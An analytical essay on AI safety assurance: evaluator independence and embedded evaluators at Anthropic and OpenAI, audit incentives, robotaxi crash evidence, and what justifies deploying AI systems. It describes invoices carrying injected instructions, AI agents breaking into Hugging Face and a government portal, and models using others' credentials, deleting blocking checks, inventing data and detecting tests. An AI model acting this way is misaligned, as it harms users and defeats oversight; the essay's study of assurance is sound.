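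### When an assessor's word is evidence

A favourable report is evidence of safety if the assessor would probably have written a different one about an unsafe system. Whether that is so depends on five conditions.

The first is competence. An auditor who has never heard of indirect prompt injection will approve Alder and Birch alike. The assessor also needs enough time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site in total to investigate July's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

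Access is just as important. An assessor who can only send invoices to the agent may never discover that the supplier trained it on the test. Someone who can read the training data and logs has a much better chance.

Independence means that the assessor loses nothing by reporting a failure. Payment by the developer is the obvious threat, but an assessor might also hope for later work from the developer, own shares in it, or work in the same office as its staff.

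The assessor must also be free to publish. Suppose safe agents pass an audit 95% of the time and unsafe agents 20% of the time. A bank that initially thought an agent had a 50% chance of being safe should be about 83% sure once it has passed. But suppose the supplier may commission three audits in private and show the bank only a favourable one. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the supplier of an unsafe agent has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. A bank that is shown a pass should then be only about 67% sure that the agent is safe, even though the auditors are as accurate as before.

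Finally, assessors have to face consequences for their errors, because those who risk nothing by being wrong have less reason to keep looking for problems. A notified body, for example, can lose its designation, and its insurer may have to pay.

### Outsiders inside the frontier developers

Six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. In principle, the auditor or the board could notice a weakness that the company's managers miss. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It does little to meet the conditions above unless the company's contract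 with its auditor meets them.

The two companies had already promised more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access" the same day.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account to the public for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can therefore see the information and publish their conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise,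 independence, deep access and the freedom to publish, which covers the first four conditions above but leaves out consequences for error.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, which six METR employees have had since October. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An approving report from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, even if SecureBio's staff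 were equally skilled, because Anthropic could have blocked a critical one.

The third evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards among the tasks. When Anthropic announced the deal in September, it promised access comparable to an employee's. By mid-October it was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

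OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining its four claims about models that might subvert their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will also assess its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
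- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an assessment, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but an outsider couldn't treat it as a check on OpenAI.

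The terms for two of the others are public in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They differ considerably from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks, after OpenAI has approved each of them |
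| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Redactions the developer can seek | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
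| Further limits on publication | No veto over findings | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three assessors may tell the public how these limits affected their work. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether an assessor looked and found nothing or was not allowed to look. Transluce will report what extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. It will also give the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

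The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious than the redactions. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. That might not matter to a bank that buys only released models, but anyone worried about what a model could do inside OpenAI before its release wouldn't see the most relevant finding.

Anthropic's terms for METR are better on nearly every point, but Anthropic also withholds important details of model architecture. It fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for competitors. The worry is reasonable, as METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the risk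 assessment really depends on them, but METR has to trust Anthropic to recognise those cases.

### Payment

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI also doesn't pay Transluce or its staff for their work on the OpenAI pilot, and covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

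Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate AI safety in-house, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic defends the payment as urgent and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that a frontier company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. The letter therefore allows a fixed fee. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers. That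 partnership looks like the kind of other significant business the letter rules out. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, Accenture's consultants would find Claude harder to sell.

### Critics and the companies' replies

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Employees can point out what an assessor has missed, but if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. People with serious worries about their employer are the least likely to accept that condition.

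OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot. OpenAI adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant either request.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or allow different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine has a conflict of interest. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to the article, OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR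 had proposed.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo won't be able to reach a definite finding. If they are right, the pilot would provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe, though Apollo's public complaint suggests that OpenAI can't easily silence its assessors.

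thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but considers that the company has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less. Both claims can be true, and they show how much depends on which promise the public remembers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence on similar grounds.

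METR's record gives some evidence both for and against the independence of assessors. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it resisted. Some supporting details were removed from the report without any note to the reader. Yet in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, a criticism that a captured assessor would be very unlikely to publish. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after a short pilot review in 2026.

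Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem by withholding the embedded team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This limits leaks but has little effect on friendships. The complaint about METR's lack of authority is harder to answer, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish a report and rely on others to act on it.

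### Proposed and statutory audits

Legislators could provide the missing authority. California's SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make a bad certificate more harmful. If a verifier accepted Birch's 99.9% criterion, a customer who lost money to a fraudster might find it harder to recover the loss than if Birch had no certificate.

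AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor is competent, so it is weaker than accreditation. Its main benefit is that it would give auditors a reason to be careful.

In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal duty deals with part of Gyges's complaint, because a developer cannot cancel an audit that the law requires. A developer can still look for a lenient auditor, unless the law also controls who chooses the auditor and who pays.

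### Whether private verifiers should compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the fullest case for private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

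Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, also favours private verifiers under public oversight. Such verifiers can pay for scarce expertise and revise their tests as soon as a new attack appears. The delays to Europe's harmonised standards suggest that this speed would be useful.

Scholl, a critic of paid verification, compares verifiers with credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Bond issuers pay for the ratings, so a strict agency may lose customers to a more lenient one. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Faulty models of the housing market also contributed, so the figure alone doesn't show how much harm the payments did.

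Hadfield and Clark can answer that nobody licensed the rating agencies on the basis of results. In their scheme, a verifier that approved too many bad systems would go out of business. This works only if the government can measure the results soon enough. For invoice agents it could, because banks count their losses from fraud, and a verifier whose clients lost fifty times as much as other banks would stand out within a year. But catastrophes that might happen once in decades are too rare to measure in time. A lenient verifier of frontier models could have a perfect record until one happened, and meanwhile it would win clients from stricter rivals.

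### Evidence from other fields

AI assurance is too new for good data on which arrangements produce honest assessments, but researchers have studied the question in credit ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers in 1974. Before the change, Moody's already charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until they no longer differed from those of Moody's. The rise occurred among bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower quality, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest. The study can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate, but it suggests that who paid for a rating affected it.

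Competition can make this worse. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Those customers wanted a pass, much as an AI developer wants a certificate. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, but it counts against the expectation that competition among verifiers will improve their work.

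Lax certification may also attract untrustworthy clients. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used a separate service's tests for spam and harmful downloads to compare websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of all the sites tested. Honest sites had less need of a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep dishonest ones out. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

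If the same pattern held for invoice agents, a bank that put the probability of a supplier being safe at 50% should lower it to about 31% on seeing the seal. The bank would probably raise it instead. In research that BSI cites to promote its new schemes, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that those auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

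The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system, which allocated auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended partly on accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

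The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements. But it shows that third-party audits can be nearly worthless under one set of rules and fairly reliable under another, in the same industry and at the same time.

A banking regulator could copy most of this scheme for invoice agents. Suppliers would pay into a pool, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second laboratory would recheck some of the results with 300 new hostile invoices. If an auditor reported that Birch's agent obeyed at most 1 in 1,000 hostile invoices when it actually obeyed about 1 in 20, the second laboratory should see about 15 unauthorised payments instead of none, and the auditor would have to explain the difference. Frontier models are harder to recheck. A second team can repeat a measurement of how often an agent obeys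 a stranger, but two honest teams might disagree about whether a model would ever turn against its developer, and repeating the test wouldn't settle which team was right.

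## Automated driving as a test of the combination

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. They are useful for judging standards, robustness testing and assurance together because companies must report the taxis' crashes to a federal agency, so outsiders can check whether a car that its developer declared safe enough turned out to be so. The taxis are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only in stated conditions, such as the streets of a particular city.

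### What each instrument demands

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must cover, from pedestrians' odd behaviour to poor maintenance, and requires an assessor independent of the development team. It sets no maximum crash rate and no driving test. The developer must also choose indicators to watch after release. For example, a developer who claims that a car detects ambulances in good time might count how often it detects one late. An assessor can reject a case that ignores ambulances, but the developer decides what level of safety is acceptable.

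ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. Older car standards cover faults, such as broken parts and programming errors, and designs that work as intended but are not good enough. A network that misses people in wheelchairs because few appeared in its training data is hard to place in either group. Engineers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive requirements for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, check that the data cover the conditions the car will meet, test the component, and set out an argument that it is safe. The document does not set an acceptable error rate.

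UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires approval in two stages. First, a national authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then has to show, for each type of vehicle, that it identified the risks, dealt with them and tested its measures, and the authority checks this with its own tests. At least once a year, the manufacturer reports what its monitoring for attacks has found. Under a rule like this, Birch would have passed the first stage with its management system, and would then have had to show that it had identified and dealt with the risks of the agent itself and tested its measures.

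The newest instrument covers automated driving as a whole. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes roughly ten years of work leading up to the adoption. The instrument consists of a UN Regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members and Japan, and a Global Technical Regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

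The new rules combine all four kinds of evidence. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, also lists a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

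*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (WAM, 2026) reports that the new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. This is more definite than the AI Act's "appropriate level", but it is hard to check against crash statistics, which include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, uses a similar benchmark before release, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It can compare its software with that driver in simulation but can't compare their crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

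Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the UN Regulation, since new UN Regulations normally take effect after about six months. The Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into their own law. As of late 2026, the rules have therefore been adopted but are largely untried. Waymo built its record in the United States, where UL 4600 is voluntary and Regulation 155 does not apply, so its record cannot show that these instruments work.

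### Waymo's crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues examined 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to September 2025. They took human crashes and mileage for 2023 from the four counties where Waymo did most of its driving, then weighted them to match the places and hours in which the cars operated.

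The weighting matters because people crash far more often at night. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, their crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the average. The share of driving done overnight is four times as high for robotaxis as for people, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Without the weighting, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to between 69% and 75%, which is still large.

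| Source | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Same counties, matched for place and time | Any injury | −82% (−77% to −88%) |
| | | | Airbag deployed | −86% (−80% to −93%) |
| | | | Serious injury or death | −90% (−78% to −100%) |
| Waymo's data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Same areas, matched for place | Any injury | −82% |
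| | | | Serious injury or death | −95% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Same urban areas | Crash worth reporting to police | −68% |
| | | | Any injury | −81% |

Waymo's newer figures are based on few serious crashes. Its cars were in about 3, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

The IIHS figures are the best check on the company's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published them in July 2026 in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The main obstacle was that companies and people report different things. Until 2025, a robotaxi that scraped its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash, whereas people fail to report about a third of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo's researchers deal with this by raising the human count of injury crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger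 (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the preprint behind the IIHS figures, worked from the other end:

1. They took 1,692 federal crash records for all companies from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They read the written accounts and removed incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and trifles such as a blow from a parking barrier. That left 736.
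3. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case.

Only 22% of the incidents passed that last test, and 64 of them involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75% because of chance alone. That range doesn't include the added uncertainty from the researchers' judgement.

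Results also differ by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes, and IIHS did not adjust for Waymo's cars driving more in busy neighbourhoods. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two further limits of the IIHS comparison. Neither side includes freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell about as much as injury crashes. This seems a good answer to the second limit, but the first remains, because a record on city streets is weak evidence about driving at 70 miles per hour.

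Outsiders must also take Waymo's mileage on trust, since no federal rule requires companies to publish it. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if there were none. Rival operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which it can do for every company that reports crashes. Its results point in the same direction as the Waymo studies, but the mix of crashes cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

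Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They have driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need, but that figure assumed the fleet had no deaths and was compared with the national average. Waymo's researchers found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, where the national average overstates the risk threefold. A fleet compared with Boston's drivers would therefore need roughly 800 million miles without a death. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths.

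Waymo also accepts that crash data do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that claim in a safety case before releasing each configuration of the system, and later uses the crash record to check the reasoning. Because the record pools many software versions, it is better evidence about Waymo's process than about the version on the road today. Waymo reports that an independent auditor found that its remote assistance programme, through which a car can request human help with an unusual scene, conforms to industry best practice. The audit is reassuring about the people who provide that help, but has little bearing on how the software drives without it.

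### A fault that caused no crashes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars doing the same, and by late November the school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

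Waymo updated its software by mid-November. In December it formally recalled more than 3,000 cars, though the recall consisted of the update they had already received. The district kept reporting violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

None of the illegal passes that prompted the recall hurt anyone, so they added nothing to the crash counts. A fleet could halve its injuries while repeatedly doing something that would eventually kill a child. A passer-by and a school district made the fault public, with evidence that Waymo did not control. A count of illegal passes, the kind of measure UL 4600 calls for, would have given a better warning than any crash rate.

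The correction also shows how automated fleets differ from human drivers. One software update can improve thousands of cars overnight, but if it is inadequate, every car keeps the fault. Engineers therefore need to keep counting violations after a repair.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

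Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that they had meant to rely on a video to show it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

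The software fault was probably repairable, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. The omission did more damage because it gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company had told them. The omitted part, what the car did after it first stopped, revealed a dangerous fault that every other car in the fleet shared. Without it, the event would have looked like a crash that a human started and that involved a robotaxi only by bad luck.

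Independent research also has the weakness of relying on companies' own accounts. Teoh and colleagues judged which crashes were serious from the companies' written reports. They classed 35% of Cruise's reported incidents as possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise's cars may have had worse crashes, or the company may have reported fewer minor ones. Mileage data might have helped settle the question, but Cruise did not publish enough of it.

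Regulators can rely less on a company's candour by collecting evidence that the company cannot edit. The new UN rules require each car to carry a device that records safety-relevant data for oversight. Heavy penalties for withholding information also help, but only if someone discovers that it was withheld.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The bank's invoice agent resembles a robotaxi in that it has one job, human clerks did that job before it, and the bank can count the money that goes missing. Suppose the clerks used to pay five fraudulent invoices a year and the agent pays one in its first year. An agent no better than the clerks would have had about a 4% chance of paying one or fewer, so a single year is fair evidence of an improvement. The bank would have to compare like with like, as the crash researchers do. If the agent handled only small invoices from established suppliers,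 the clerks' record with all invoices would be the wrong baseline.

Robotaxis and the bank's agent face different risks from attackers. Pedestrians don't study Waymo's software to find a way of stepping off the kerb that it misses, so last year's crash rate is a reasonable guide to next year's on the same streets. People do attack cars, which is why Regulation 155 exists, but they usually have to break into the software or tamper with what the sensors detect. Fraudsters look for wording that the agent misses, and they only have to send it in an invoice, which the agent is meant to read. The bank should therefore adopt the regulation's continuous monitoring and rely less on its own past results than a robotaxi company can.

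This kind of evidence is much harder to gather for a frontier model, which has no equivalent of the mapped area a self-driving car is limited to. Many uses also lack a human baseline. A company could compare a model's medical advice with a doctor's, but no profession answers questions from millions of strangers on every subject. Some of the worst harms are also hard to count. A collision leaves wreckage and a police report, but a developer may never learn that a model's answer helped someone build a weapon.

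Waymo could also limit the damage from a mistaken safety case by starting small. It drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Even if its first cars had been ten times as likely as human drivers to have a serious crash, the chance of one in 2020 would have been about 7%. AI developers can stage a release too, but a limited release reveals only the faults that show up among a few users, and a single failure of a dangerous enough model could do irreversible harm even in a small release.

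The reporting system is the easiest part to copy. Incident reports mean little without a measure of use, as the missing robotaxi mileage shows. If one developer reported ten cases of agents exceeding their permissions and another reported two, a regulator would need to know how many tasks each company's agents had performed. Both companies would also have to use the same threshold for an incident, or the one that reported more conscientiously would look worse. Reports must also be prompt. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that one of its models had broken into a government portal, whereas California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision.

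California could act that quickly because Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road. No American regulator issues such permits for frontier models, so an official who found a similar omission by an AI developer would have to rely on slower remedies, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, while the model stayed in use.

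## Whether the three together justify deployment

Crash records show afterwards whether a company was right to put a car on the road, but the company has to decide before they exist. Anyone who decides to deploy an AI system on the strength of standards, robustness engineering and assurance relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The requirements cover the serious ways in which the system can cause harm.
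2. Tests and proofs show that the system meets those requirements under the conditions that users and attackers will create.
3. The argument from this evidence to safety is sound, and someone able and free to reject it has checked it.
4. The system in use is still the one that the assessors examined.
5. The residual risk is below a threshold set by someone entitled to set it.

If all five premises are true, the owner can deploy the system at acceptable risk, though deployment may still not be worthwhile. If any premise is false, the system may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

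### Do the requirements cover the serious harms?

Standards do most to support the first premise, because their drafters have usually seen more systems fail than any one bank has. But a standard can list only the hazards somebody has already thought of, and a new kind of system can fail in a new way. After investigating break-ins by its own agents, OpenAI called in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. A developer that met every existing standard would still have lacked whatever the stronger ones would add.

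The best reply is that requirements can limit effects instead of listing causes. The bank's payment server rejects payments to any account that isn't on the approved list, whether the agent has obeyed a fraudster, misread a digit or failed in a way nobody has identified yet. This works wherever the harm has to pass through a point that the owner controls. The bank would need further limits for other harms, such as paying an approved supplier twice.

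A frontier model that answers questions has no equivalent of the payment server, because the harm happens later, when somebody uses the answer. The developer can make the first premise true for harms it names, such as help with biological weapons, and should limit its claim to those harms.

### Do the tests match real conditions?

Robustness engineering supplies the evidence for the second premise, but attackers choose their methods after the tests are over. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accepts that the company can't put a model into every situation it might meet. The company instead relies on fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

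Each of the three leaves a gap. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, the AI agents have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their work and inventing data without telling the user. But this method can't show how often models do such things in ordinary use. If the bank's testers spent a week provoking the agent and got it to skip a payment check, they would know the failure was possible, but not whether to expect it every day or once a decade.

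Developers can reply that a substitute for real use is informative if somebody has compared the two. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved, and wrote new tests based on the incidents. Improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, even though some of them could detect that they were being tested.

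This is a good reason to trust tests that compare two agents, but a weaker reason to trust the failure rates they measure, and the bank's tolerance is a failure rate. A test could correctly rank Alder's agent above Birch's and still understate both agents' failures by a factor of five. The bank should therefore depend on the test results as little as it can. Because of its approved-account list, the model's behaviour already matters mainly for the 100 hostile invoices a year that come from listed suppliers.

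### Can anyone reject the argument?

Assurance supports the third premise, but the people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Everyone in this chain belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November can criticise it in public, within the limits of their contracts, but can't stop a release.

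The knowledge, the independence and the power can belong to different people. The developer's engineers can write the argument, an outsider can attack it, and somebody else can refuse to proceed. The bank's directors probably couldn't find flaws in a supplier's tests themselves, but they can hire a laboratory to look for them and decline to buy the agent if it finds any.

The public has no such choice about a frontier model. Patients at a hospital attacked by an AI agent never agreed to the agent's release, so someone has to be able to refuse on their behalf. Unless a regulator can refuse, as California did with Cruise, the third premise is true only if the developer is willing to reject its own argument.

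### What happens when the system changes?

An assessment applies to one version of a system in one setting. Suppose the supplier updates the bank's agent every month and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw within a year is about 46%. The supplier may also have no reason to mention an update it considers minor.

Giving the agent new tools can matter even more than giving it a new model. If the bank lets the agent answer suppliers' emails, an attacker could use an invoice to instruct it to send one supplier's account details to someone else. The proof about the payment server would still be correct, and the test on 3,000 invoices would still show no unauthorised payment, but neither covers data leaks.

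More capable models can also make old tests less useful. OpenAI notes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. HeadTopics reports that the company also thinks the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough to trust a more capable successor.

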